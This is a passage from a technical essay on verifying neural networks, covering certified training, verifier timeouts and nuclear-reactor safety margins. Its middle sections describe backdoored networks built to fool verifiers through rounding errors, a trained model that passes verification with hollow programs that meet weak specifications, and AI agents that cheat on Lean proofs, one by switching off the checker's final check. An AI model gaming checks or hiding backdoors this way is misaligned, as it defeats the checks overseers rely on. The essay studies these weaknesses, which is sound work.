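That limits what networks can compute, because they rely on cancellation. In a two-layer network with ten inputs and ten outputs, each input can push each output up or down, so there are 100 signs. If IBP is to be exact and none of the network's numbers is zero, training can choose only 19 of those signs freely, and they determine the other 81. A network restricted in this way can represent fewer patterns, so it classifies fewer images correctly.

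SABR and MTL-IBP raise tightness less than pure IBP training does, and the networks they produce perform better. A network can be robust without being tight, and branch and bound can recover some of the missing precision after training.

### The accuracy of certified networks

Most research on certified training uses small pictures. CIFAR-10 has ten kinds of object, such as cats and aeroplanes, and TinyImageNet has 200. *Standard accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. *Certified accuracy* is the share that it classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly under every allowed change. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with published results for earlier methods:

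| Test and allowed change | Training method | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.5 | 56.0 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 64.4 |
| | AD-CERT | 79.2 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.5 | 35.3 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.3 | 35.4 |
| | AD-CERT | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.8 | 19.8 |
| | MTL-IBP | 36.0 | 27.7 |
| | AD-CERT | 40.1 | 28.2 |

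Ordinary training commonly produces networks that classify well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but verifiers can usually prove almost nothing about their robustness. At 2/255, AD-CERT's network makes at least twice as many mistakes on unaltered images as ordinarily trained networks do, though many of those networks are larger. At 8/255, it misclassifies nearly half of the unaltered images, an error rate few developers would accept in a product.

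SortNet, a different architecture, does better in one of these tests. Its building blocks limit how fast the output can change as the input changes, and it certifies 40.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 with a standard accuracy of 54.8 per cent. But it falls well behind AD-CERT in the other two.

Small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better. Every method has settings, such as α in MTL-IBP, that trade standard accuracy against certified accuracy. Researchers have usually published results for only one choice of settings, so a new method may look better only because its inventors tuned it more carefully or chose a different trade-off. Kaulen and colleagues ran up to 300 trials of each method in each test and kept the settings that no others beat on both kinds of accuracy.

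The older methods improved a lot with proper tuning. CROWN-IBP, from 2020, gained nearly 6 points of standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 over the best published result. At 8/255 all the methods performed about equally well, and plain IBP was among the best for anyone who wanted higher standard accuracy. Much of the apparent progress at that level therefore came from tuning. The newer methods have a real advantage when the allowed changes are smaller. Tuning helped there too, with MTL-IBP gaining about 2 points on both measures for TinyImageNet.

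Kaulen and colleagues also criticise the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images. When they chose settings using separate images, the CIFAR-10 results were consistently worse. Published figures, including those for older methods in the table, are therefore probably somewhat too high.

### Robust but impossible to prove

Some of the lost accuracy comes from making a network robust, and some from making its robustness provable. Adversarially trained networks help separate the two losses, because their training makes them resist attacks without making them easier to verify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares them with certified networks of the same architecture. In the table, accuracy under attack is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly when attacked with AutoAttack, a standard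 set of attack programs.

| Test and allowed change | Training | Standard accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.2 | 73.3 | 1.2 |
| | Certified | 81.6 | 70.7 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.2 | 41.6 | 0.0 |
| | Certified | 55.1 | 36.8 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 47.2 | 34.2 | 17.4 |
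| | Certified | 43.8 | 32.3 | 32.6 |

Certified accuracy here covers only the first 500 test images, which is why the last figure slightly exceeds the accuracy under attack.

At 2/255, AutoAttack failed to fool the adversarially trained network on 73 per cent of images, but the verifier could prove robustness for only 1 per cent, even when given up to ten minutes per image. The true share of robust images lies between these figures. If AutoAttack finds most harmful changes, nearly all of the verifier's rejections of images that withstood the attack are false.

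Certified training removes most false rejections. On the full test set, AD-CERT's network at 2/255 classified 68.4 per cent of images correctly under attack, and the verifier certified 65.1 per cent. At most 3.3 per cent of images are therefore robust but unproven, so the verifier falsely rejects no more than about one robust image in 20. The corresponding maximum is about one in 40 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and one in ten for TinyImageNet.

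In De Palma's comparison, provability lowered standard accuracy by almost 7 points at 2/255 and by 23 points at 8/255. Robustness can't have lowered it by more than 22 points at 8/255, since the adversarially trained network scored 78.2 per cent and no network can score above 100. So at 8/255, provability lowered accuracy more than robustness did, however accurate an ordinary network would have been. At 2/255, if an ordinary network gets between 90 and 95 per cent right, robustness lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points, and the drop from provability was near the top of that range.

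How much of the loss in accuracy comes from robustness and how much from provability depends on which networks one compares. Melis and colleagues found a gap of 20 points at 8/255, but their adversarially trained network, at 73.6 per cent, was less accurate than De Palma's. By their figures, robustness and provability might reduce accuracy by about the same amount.

The certified networks also did slightly worse under attack. At 8/255, De Palma's certified network still classified 36.8 per cent of images correctly, compared with 41.6 per cent for the adversarially trained one. A stronger attack might reverse this, since it could break the adversarially trained network but not the proofs. It would have to find harmful changes that AutoAttack missed for about 5 per cent of all images. Unless such an attack exists, a gate that demanded proof would make the developer switch to a less accurate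 and less robust network.

Researchers disagree about whether training networks to be verifiable has to reduce their accuracy. Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof by Baader and others that networks certifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. In principle, then, a network can be provable without losing accuracy, although the proof doesn't show how to train one. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limit at 8/255, where teachers helped little. At 2/255 the loss of accuracy has clearly shrunk. The plain IBP network in Melis and colleagues' comparison is about 21 points less accurate than De Palma's adversarially trained network, while De Palma's own certified network trails it by a third as much.

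### When the verifier runs out of time

Certified training makes networks easier to verify, but some checks still take too long. Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and tested each on 10,000 images using the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with tighter bounds than IBP's. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 (5 per cent) were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds. Run one after another on one computer, these would have taken up about 35 days without producing an answer.

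Timeouts can make the wrong network look better. Kaulen trained a network of the usual width and a wider one for CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

| Network | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Timeouts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual width | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
| Wider | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 |

The wider network is more accurate and may also be more robust. If both networks were robust on every image where the verifier timed out, the wider one would be robust on 74.6 per cent of images and the narrower one on 72.6 per cent. But a verification requirement that counted only completed proofs would score the narrower network almost 6 points higher.

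Kaulen then chose 60 of the checks for VNN-COMP 2026, an annual competition between verifiers. They ranged from checks that α,β-CROWN had finished within 10 seconds to 18 that had timed out. The competition allowed an average of six minutes for each. Ladner and colleagues report the results, of which the top five were:

| Tool | Proved robust | Found a harmful change | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
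| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 27 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 40 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 44 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 49 |

α,β-CROWN's 63 per cent success rate understates how well it does on typical images, because the sample contains so many hard ones. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then computes bounds without splitting into cases, found as many harmful changes as the best tools but proved no cases safe. Almost all the difficulty in this benchmark is therefore in proving that safe cases are safe.

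Vibecheck came second overall in the competition, with 2,279 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. If AI makes good verifiers this quick to write, people who develop neural networks may find it easier to get a verifier improved and have less need to change their networks.

A verifier written quickly could also contain bugs, though the organisers counted no wrong answers from Vibecheck in the main part of the competition. They counted 94 from NeuralSAT. Wrong answers include reports of a harmful change without a valid example. The organisers eventually want tools to supply a proof whenever they declare a network robust, much as BCF does for the Linux kernel.

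Giving the verifier more computing time may not be worthwhile, even though it would reduce timeouts. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image for CIFAR-10, the total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208, and the same settings still performed best. They want researchers to aim for networks that can be verified with little computation instead of waiting longer for a few more proofs.

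### How large a network can be

Verifiers have become much better at checking small networks. One benchmark in the competition consists of 186 checks on 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. When researchers first ran these checks, some took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per check.

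The competition includes image networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters (the values learned in training). On two of these networks, α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 checks within 100 seconds each, even though its developers had removed the images that a simpler method could verify. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of its checks allow only one pixel to change.

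The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some image-generating networks in the competition have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that can vary, so a verifier has far less to search than it would with a photograph. Larger and more varied sets of images also make certification harder. On a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma's method reached 28.6 per cent standard accuracy and 14.1 per cent certified accuracy for changes of only 1/255.

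Transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, are even harder to verify. The two image-classifying transformers in the competition have only 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. To make them verifiable, their designers limited them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. They classify about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Language models are far beyond what these tools can verify, because they have billions of parameters and run repeatedly on their own output. The competition's language benchmark instead uses two networks with about 4,000 parameters each, one of which detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns the user's sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks that the small network gives the right answer for every list within a certain range. The proof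 doesn't cover the language model, so a rewording that produces numbers outside that range could still get a wrong answer.

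## Passing verification without being safe

A developer whose system fails verification can also try to get an approval that doesn't show the system is safe. The verifier may be wrong about the system people will run, because it has a bug or checks a simplified version. The specification may be so weak that an unsafe system meets it. Or the developer may doctor the evidence, for instance by hiding a false assumption in a proof.

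In the gate model, these all count as gaming. False alarms can motivate gaming, because a developer who can't get a safe system approved honestly has more reason to look for a trick. But a trick works only if the check has a gap, and such gaps exist whether or not the verifier raises false alarms.

### Rounding errors

Most neural network verifiers reason as if the network computed with exact numbers. Real networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round after each operation. The 64-bit format keeps about 16 digits, so it can't tell 10¹⁷ + 1 from 10¹⁷. The answer to a sum can therefore depend on the order of the steps:

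(10¹⁷ + 1) − 10¹⁷ = 0

(10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1 = 1

Ordinary networks don't contain such huge numbers, and their rounding errors are tiny. But a verifier that treats the network's arithmetic as exact approves a network even if the margin is only a billionth above zero, and a rounding error can push a margin that small below zero. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, these errors are large enough to invalidate many of such verifiers' proofs.

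In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for such cases with MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in principle. They trained one network on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10.

1. They took a test image that MIPVerify approved and dimmed it until the verifier only just approved it.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the allowed change that brought the margin closest to zero.
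3. They made random changes of about two ten-millionths to the pixels until rounding tipped the network into a wrong answer.

They tried this on 32 images from each collection, with five ways of running the network on ordinary processors and graphics chips. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a harmful change that MIPVerify had ruled out. The attack succeeded in 32 of 64 cases against a fast method with large rounding errors, and in 8 of 64 against the most resistant method. An approval may therefore hold on one machine and fail on another. The 82 cases came from a deliberate search at the edge of what the verifier approves, so they don't show how often it is wrong about ordinary images.

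CROWN, a looser verifier, did better here. It approved 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones, all of which MIPVerify approved. The over-approximation that causes CROWN's false alarms also kept it from approving these borderline cases.

### Networks built to fool a verifier

That padding offers less protection if the attacker can design the network. Jia and Rinard built a network with a ReLU that should always stay off, but so narrowly that rounding errors could switch it on. The network passed verification with CROWN, but they still found harmful input changes on all five implementations. They also warned against relying on a simple safety margin, such as verifying changes of up to 0.1 and claiming safety only up to 0.09999, because an attacker can build a network that magnifies the errors.

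In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) hid a switch in a network that recognises digits. The switch depends on a sum like the one above. When the network runs, it adds the 1 last and gets 1. The software inside MIPVerify adds the numbers in another order and gets 0, so in the verifier's calculation the switch never turns on. In use, the switch turns on whenever the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network then changes every answer to the next digit, such as 3 to 4.

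Test images never trigger the switch, because their top-left pixel is always black, so the network's accuracy stayed at 98.11 per cent. MIPVerify checked all the test images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1, and reported an error rate of 4.38 per cent under such changes, the same as for the original network. The true rate was 100 per cent, because brightening one pixel was enough to make any answer wrong.

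A weight of 10¹⁷ would look suspicious to anyone who inspected the network, but in a smaller example, Zombori and colleagues spread a factor of similar size over 50 layers, so each weight needs to be only about 2.

Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence, which is to change every weight at random by up to a billionth of its value. This doesn't affect accuracy, but about half the time it permanently disables the switch. When the switch still worked, MIPVerify found the problem on 98.3 per cent of test images. An authority could therefore approve only the slightly altered copy. But they expect other numerical attacks to be possible, and their defence is specific to this one.

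Even a verifier that has been proved correct can be wrong about a deployed network. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a verifier that other researchers had formally verified. The verifier relies on a *Lipschitz constant*, which limits how fast the margin can change as the input changes. If the margin is 2, the constant is 5 and the input can move by 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so the verifier approves.

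Murray first searched for mistaken approvals in three ordinarily built networks. For changes of the usual size, the search found none among the test images. It did find some among specially chosen images, but only for changes of about two millionths or less.

Murray then tampered with the digit network by adding a million to every value in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect afterwards. In exact arithmetic, the two steps cancel almost perfectly. But the 32-bit format stores numbers near a million in steps of a sixteenth, so much of the detail is lost to rounding. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the verifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a harmful change within the usual limit. After similar tampering, at least 204 approvals proved wrong for a network trained on pictures of clothing, and 370 for one trained on CIFAR-10.

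Murray also describes networks in which other researchers planted backdoors that are triggered by the computer running the network, not by the input. The trigger can be the order in which the computer adds numbers or the precision it uses. Such a network could behave well on a regulator's computer and badly on a customer's.

Attackers who plant a backdoor want the unsafe behaviour, so their motive does not come from false alarms. They only need an opportunity, which comes from the difference between the network the verifier analyses and the one that runs.

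### What it costs to allow for rounding

False alarms help explain why that opportunity exists. A verifier can stay sound by allowing for rounding, but it then rejects more networks. Murray built such a verifier, and it rejected every case that the attacks had refuted. The table gives the share of test images that each network classified correctly and the verifier certified.

| Images | Exact numbers assumed (%) | Rounding allowed for (%) | Rounding measured in advance (%) |
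|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| Clothing | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 |
| Letters and digits, 62 classes | 75.4 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| Letters and digits, 47 classes | 71.3 | 68.3 | 70.1 |

For the last column, Murray ran the network at higher precision to measure some of its rounding errors, which made it possible to use a smaller but still sound allowance. Allowing for rounding loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where the basic allowance loses more than half. In its 32-bit mode, ERAN, an older verifier that allows for rounding, certified almost nothing on four of the five networks.

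Most of the lost certificates are probably false rejections, at least for the three networks on which Murray looked for harmful changes and found none. An honest developer therefore has good reason to prefer a verifier that ignores rounding, since it approves more and will rarely be wrong about their network. A regulator can't safely make the same choice, because some submitted networks may come from people who know that the verifier ignores rounding.

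Developers could also remove the problem by redesigning the network. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting its numbers to a coarse grid, so that rounding to the grid removes small errors and the verifier's calculations match the network's exactly. Researchers know less about how to train such networks well.

### Borderline answers and proofs about verifiers

Rounding even makes it hard to tell when a verifier is wrong. In VNN-COMP, a tool that reports a violation must supply a *counterexample*, an input that breaks the property. Suppose the property is that an output stays below 1, and the highest value it can reach is 0.99995. Earlier competitions allowed small deviations, so the organisers might have accepted a counterexample whose output was only 0.99995, even though another tool had correctly proved the property.

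Ladner and colleagues explain how the organisers changed this for 2026. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the permitted range, and the organisers run the network on it themselves with fixed software. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any tool's claim to have proved the property. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a correct one. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers don't penalise tools that gave the opposite answer.

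The rule makes the results reproducible, but only for that software. A wrong approval also goes undetected unless some tool finds a counterexample, because the organisers generally don't know the right answer beforehand. The competition counted 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for Agate, an unfinished tool that ended with no points, and one for the winner, α,β-CROWN. But Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the verifiers that assume exact numbers, so a verifier with a good record in the competition could still wrongly approve a network built to exploit rounding.

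Other researchers try to prove that a verifier is sound. Designers have had to write these proofs by hand, which takes considerable expertise. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a system that automates them. The designer specifies how the verifier computes bounds for each operation in a network, and ProveSound uses a solver to check that those bounds always contain every value the operation could produce. The proof covers networks with any number of layers, so designers don't have to repeat it for each network.

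ProveSound checks the mathematical rules, not the large programs that carry them out, so it wouldn't catch a bug in those programs. Murray's work has a similar gap, because a proof assistant confirmed the theory, but the separate Python program that applies it has no proof.

### Specifications that are easy to meet

A perfect verifier will approve an unsafe system if the specification requires too little. Murray uses a definition under which a network is robust at an image if it gives every nearby image the same label. A network that labels every image "cat" meets this definition at every image.

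Certified accuracy avoids that problem on test images because it counts only correct answers, but it can't do so once the network is in use and nobody knows the correct answer. If someone alters a picture of a dog so much that the network firmly classifies it as a cat, small further changes won't alter that answer, and a verifier may certify it. The certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, but a user could easily think it means the answer is right.

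The size of the allowed change also matters, because robustness to smaller changes is much easier to certify. A developer whose network fails at 8/255 can apply for approval at 2/255 without lying.

Some certificates cover only extremely small changes. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of checks on networks that recognise objects in rooms. The permitted changes include a camera movement of 0.01 millimetres and a turn of 0.00025 degrees. These sizes are fine for comparing verifiers, but a robot moving at one metre per second would travel 0.01 millimetres in a hundred-thousandth of a second.

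The specification's limit on input changes could also have hidden the backdoor that Zombori and colleagues built. The backdoor activates only when the corner pixel brightens by more than 0.05. If the specification had allowed changes of only 0.04, a perfect verifier would have been correct not to report the backdoor, but the backdoor would still have worked.

A specification also determines which inputs the proof covers. Robustness checks usually cover only inputs close to chosen test images, so a certificate guarantees nothing about other images. In another VNN-COMP benchmark, tools must prove a safety property for every state within a bounded range. Such a proof is much more informative, but the benchmark's control tasks have only two to six dimensions, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

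False alarms give developers a direct motive to weaken the specification. A smaller limit or a narrower set of inputs removes both false and correct rejections, so a larger share of systems pass. Someone who sees only that share can't tell whether the systems have become safer. To keep developers from weakening the specification, whoever runs the verification has to set it before developers submit their systems.

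### A model trained to satisfy a verifier

Weak specifications become a bigger problem when a machine searches for any program that passes verification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small language model to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each task included an English description, a formal specification and an empty program to fill in. The model received 1 point if its program passed verification and 0.1 if the program compiled but didn't pass. It received nothing if the program didn't compile, or if the model altered the specification or switched off verification.

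The average score on 265 tasks that Tan had kept out of the training rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Given the partial credit, between 53 and 58 per cent of programs must have passed at that peak. But Tan read some of the passing programs and found that they did not compute the answers themselves. The specification for a packing problem required only that the answer not be negative, so the model's program always returned 0. Another specification contained a function that computed the area the task asked for, and the model's program just called it. The verifier correctly accepted both programs, because both met their specifications.

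Tan inspected logged answers to only five tasks, so nobody knows how much of the improvement was hollow. As a remedy, Tan had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate how faithful each specification was to the English description, how much of the solution it revealed and how hard the task was. 1,149 of 2,334 tasks from a wider collection passed this filter. Only 196 of the 677 tasks available from the original source passed.

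When the model was trained on the filtered tasks, its average score peaked at 0.247 and later fell to 0.097. The drop from 0.581 doesn't measure gaming alone, since the filter also removed easy tasks. Tan then trained the model while letting it read the verifier's error messages and try up to four times, which raised the pass rate from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent.

The training rewarded any program that passed, so a useless program received as much reward as a useful one. The model was not responding to false alarms here either. Rules against tampering couldn't have prevented this, because in these examples the model hadn't tampered with anything. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes similar behaviour in reasoning tasks, where trained models satisfied a checker by exploiting its assumptions about what counts as correct.

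### Proofs with something missing

An AI system that writes both a program and its proof can get a faulty program through verification by adding a false assumption to the proof. A proof checker has to accept the stated assumptions, and anything can be proved from a false one such as 1 = 2. Proof languages allow unproved assumptions for good reasons, such as letting people leave a gap while they work on another part. An AI agent under pressure to finish can use the same feature to skip the hard part.

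*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents write programs together with proofs in the language Lean. The benchmark has 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications, and each agent had 90 minutes per project. The strongest agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, proved 87.3 per cent of the specifications when it wrote both code and proofs, and completed 27 projects.

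The graders rejected 14 per cent of this agent's remaining specifications as cheating, which is a little under 2 per cent of all specifications if each counts equally. The figure doesn't prove that agents cheat because they are stuck, since any specification whose proof the graders reject stays on the list of failures. But an agent that has written correct code and can't find the proof has a motive to cheat, just as a developer with a falsely rejected system does.

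Ye and colleagues used several safeguards. An agent could edit only marked parts of each project, and the grading program copied those parts into a fresh version, so changes to the specifications had no effect. The program also rejected any proof that depended on an assumption outside an approved list. A set of rules and a language model checked for subtler tricks, such as proving a property of one definition while telling Lean to run a different one. Ye and colleagues don't report how many cases each safeguard caught. A language model judge can also miss cheating or raise false alarms.

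Such safeguards are necessary even with a reliable proof checker. *BenchShield* (2026) describes an agent that earned full marks on another test by submitting a Lean proof with the checker's final check switched off.

Agents also found honest ways around difficult proofs. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was correct but less efficient. The agents proved all 250 specifications with the simpler code, compared with 201 with the original algorithms. eBPF programmers make the same tradeoff when they rearrange safe code to pass the kernel's verifier.

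Vero also lets agents contest specifications by submitting a proof that the supplied code breaks one, that no program could meet one, or that several contradict each other. Ye and colleagues found and corrected several errors this way while building the benchmark. Appeals are hard to abuse because they succeed only with a valid proof. But they work only against specifications that are wrong or too strict, and an agent has no reason to contest one that is too weak.

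Better instructions may lead AI agents to use fewer unproved assumptions. Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026), in *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, gave an agent written guidance for verifying a data structure in Rust, including advice on how to divide up the task. They found that the agent could then produce strong specifications that relied on few unproved assumptions. The guidance was specific to one kind of data structure, and a developer who wanted to cheat would leave it out, so it can't replace a check on the finished proof.

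People still have to read the statements being proved. Murray used AI tools to develop the proofs about rounding. The proof assistant checked the steps of the proofs, and Murray personally checked the definitions, the assumptions and the statements of the main theorems. These are far less to read than a whole proof, but a mistake in them could make the result worthless.

### How often gaming happens

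Researchers devised all the numerical attacks to expose a weakness. The attacks show that an attacker could get a backdoor past a verifier, but not that anyone has done so with a product. Attackers may have lacked a motive so far, because they gain little from a certificate that nobody demands. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues still described official certification of AI systems as something to expect in the future.

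AI systems, by contrast, have gamed checks without anyone intending it. The model that Tan trained found weak specifications by itself, and agents in Vero tried tricks, which the graders rejected. But these were training runs and tests, so nobody relied on the resulting software. How often systems game checks also depends heavily on the setting. A model that gets thousands of attempts and a reward for each pass will find more gaps than a programmer who submits one proof.

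The recorded rates are probably too low. Vero's figure includes only the attempts the graders caught, and a trick they missed would appear in the results as a successful proof.

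## Conservative rules in nuclear power, aviation, banking and car testing

Regulators of reactors, aircraft, banks and cars rarely ask for a mathematical proof, but they face the same choice as the designer of a verifier. They can't measure or predict everything exactly, so they must decide which way to err. Many add a *safety margin*, which requires a product to perform better when assessed than it needs to in use. Like over-approximation, a margin keeps out unsafe products but also rejects some safe ones.

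Nuclear operators persuaded their regulator to reduce excessive safety margins. Makers of equipment for small aircraft often stayed out of the market, and banks reported more risk than they seemed to be taking. Car makers gamed a test that had no excessive margin.

### Realistic models for reactor cooling

If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled nuclear reactor, the water that cools the fuel can escape. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel keeps producing heat, and emergency pumps have to replace the water before the fuel's metal casing, called cladding, gets too hot. Operators can't test this on a working plant, so they have to show by calculation that the pumps would replace the water in time. US regulations require the calculated cladding temperature to stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

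From 1974, Appendix K to those regulations prescribed how to do the calculation. Operators had to assume that the reactor had been running at 102 per cent of its licensed power, that the fuel would give off 20 per cent more heat after shutdown than the engineering standard predicted, and that the emergency equipment would suffer its most damaging single failure. A real accident is unlikely to combine all of these. Interval arithmetic loses precision in a similar way, because it allows every quantity to take its worst value at once.

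The regulators were cautious because they had little experimental evidence about such accidents. Later experiments suggested that their method overestimated the peak temperature by hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit. Some plants therefore had to run at lower power, or arrange their fuel less efficiently, to avoid a temperature they would not have reached.

In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, changed the rule to let operators use a realistic model if they compared it with experiments and estimated its uncertainty (Federal Register, 1988). They then had to show a high probability that the temperature would stay below the 2,200°F limit, and the NRC considered 95 per cent high enough. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a plant fails because Appendix K gives a temperature of 2,250°F. A realistic model might predict 1,700°F, with a 5 per cent chance that the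 true figure is above 1,950°F, so the same plant would pass by 250 degrees.

Operators could also keep using Appendix K. Most commenters on this point wanted to keep it indefinitely, mainly because it was known to be conservative. Several added that a new analysis would be an unfair burden on a plant with nothing to gain. The NRC expected other equipment to limit power increases to about 5 per cent. An increase of that size would save between $18 million and $127 million per plant in replacement electricity. Some plants could save several million dollars a year in fuel and operating costs even without producing more power.

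The objections were about safety. Commissioner Asselstine of the NRC asked whether the agency should forbid power increases until it had settled its open questions about severe accidents, since a reactor running at higher power contains more radioactive material that a meltdown could release. The NRC replied that 5 per cent more power would add less than 5 per cent to that material, which it argued was negligible compared with the uncertainty about how much would escape.

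Another critic thought the change was illegal because its only basis was saving money, and saw nothing wrong with large margins. The NRC answered that margins should shrink as uncertainty does, and that excessive ones use up money that could improve safety elsewhere. More freedom in arranging the fuel could also reduce radiation damage to the reactor vessel. But the NRC conceded that the new rule might leave some plants with less emergency cooling capacity, and that the net effect on safety would vary by plant.

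The review also found an optimistic error in the pessimistic method. Appendix K had listed the Dougall-Rohsenow formula as acceptable for calculating how quickly heat leaves the fuel. Research had since shown that the formula overestimates this rate under some conditions, which makes the fuel look cooler than it would be. The NRC let plants with approved models keep the formula because the other assumptions more than made up for the error. If a plant revised its model in a way that lowered the calculated temperature by 50°F or more, it could no longer use the formula where it gave optimistic results.

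This is a good reason to be cautious about removing margins. A large margin can cover mistakes that nobody has found yet, so a regulator who reduces it has to look for those mistakes first.

### The 2 per cent margin for measuring power

Operators who kept Appendix K still had to assume 102 per cent power until the NRC relaxed this requirement too in 2000. The NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) reports that the agency searched the records of the 1974 rule and found no explanation of the 2 per cent figure. The original wording mentioned "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which suggested that the margin might also cover other things, but the NRC decided it was meant only for errors in measuring the reactor's power.

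Operators calculate that power mainly from the flow of water into the reactor or its steam generators. Most plants measured the flow from the drop in pressure across a narrowed section of pipe. Newer ultrasonic meters time pulses of sound travelling through the water, and their makers said they were more accurate. In 1999 TXU Electric, which ran the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, got an exemption from the 2 per cent margin because it had such a meter. The NRC expected other operators to ask for the same, so it changed the rule for everyone.

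For example, an operator with a licence for 3,000 megawatts of heat had to analyse an accident at 3,060 megawatts. If the operator can show that its measurements are accurate to within 0.5 per cent, it can apply to run at about 3,045 megawatts, 1.5 per cent more than before, because adding 0.5 per cent to that still gives the 3,060 already analysed. The NRC must approve each increase.

Operators used the new option widely. Fidlow (2026), in *LWR Fleet Uprate and Capacity Expansion Opportunities*, counts 73 of these increases, which added about 1,151 megawatts of electricity, roughly the output of one large reactor. Each takes two or three years and costs about $1,400 per kilowatt, less than half as much as larger increases. The larger ones have added about six times as much electricity, but many required new pumps, turbines or transformers, so their total doesn't measure what the 1988 rule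 achieved.

All six organisations that commented on the 2000 proposal supported it, but the NRC didn't accept all their arguments. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, claimed that better measurement would make plants safer, because they would be less likely to exceed the power assumed in the analysis. The NRC pointed out that a plant using the better measurement to run at higher power may lose a little safety overall. It accepted that loss because 1 per cent more power raises the calculated peak temperature by only about 15°F, far less than the other margins in Appendix K.

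The institute also asked the NRC to let plants whose measurements were off by more than 2 per cent offset the excess against other pessimistic assumptions. The NRC refused. An operator could follow Appendix K as a whole or do a full realistic analysis, but could not relax Appendix K one assumption at a time.

### When the better meters were wrong

A measured margin is only as reliable as the measurement. In *Revision of Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models," to 10 CFR Part 50* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, supported the new rule but noted that nobody had defined "uncertainty". A meter with "1 per cent uncertainty" might or might not be within 1 per cent of the true value 95 per cent of the time. The committee also asked how operators should combine the errors of several instruments.

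Some of the meters were less accurate than claimed. The power company Exelon began installing one type at its Byron and Braidwood plants in 1999. Byron then appeared able to produce more power than Braidwood, although the reactors were identical. In *INPO Classifies Overpower Condition as Significant*, Crane (2004) told Exelon's staff that the company had eventually found that the meters gave false readings and that all four reactors had run above their licensed power, one at up to 102.6 per cent.

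According to the NRC's *SRXB Hot Topics* (2007), this type of meter, sold by Westinghouse as Crossflow, had led six plants to exceed their licensed power. The NRC had approved it in March 2000 after a review that did not adequately address how water flows through real pipes. One weakness was the assumption that a meter calibrated in a laboratory would be equally accurate in a plant. After seven years, the NRC suspended its approval for new uses (NRC, 2007). It also re-examined Caldon's competing meter and found it sound.

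The plants that exceeded their limits had installed the meters to correct their older instruments. They had not used the new rule, so they still had to assume 102 per cent power in their accident analyses. That 2 per cent margin covered most of the error, though not quite all of it in Byron's worst case. Exelon reported that the reactor stayed within its safety criteria even then, and the NRC judged the safety significance to be low.

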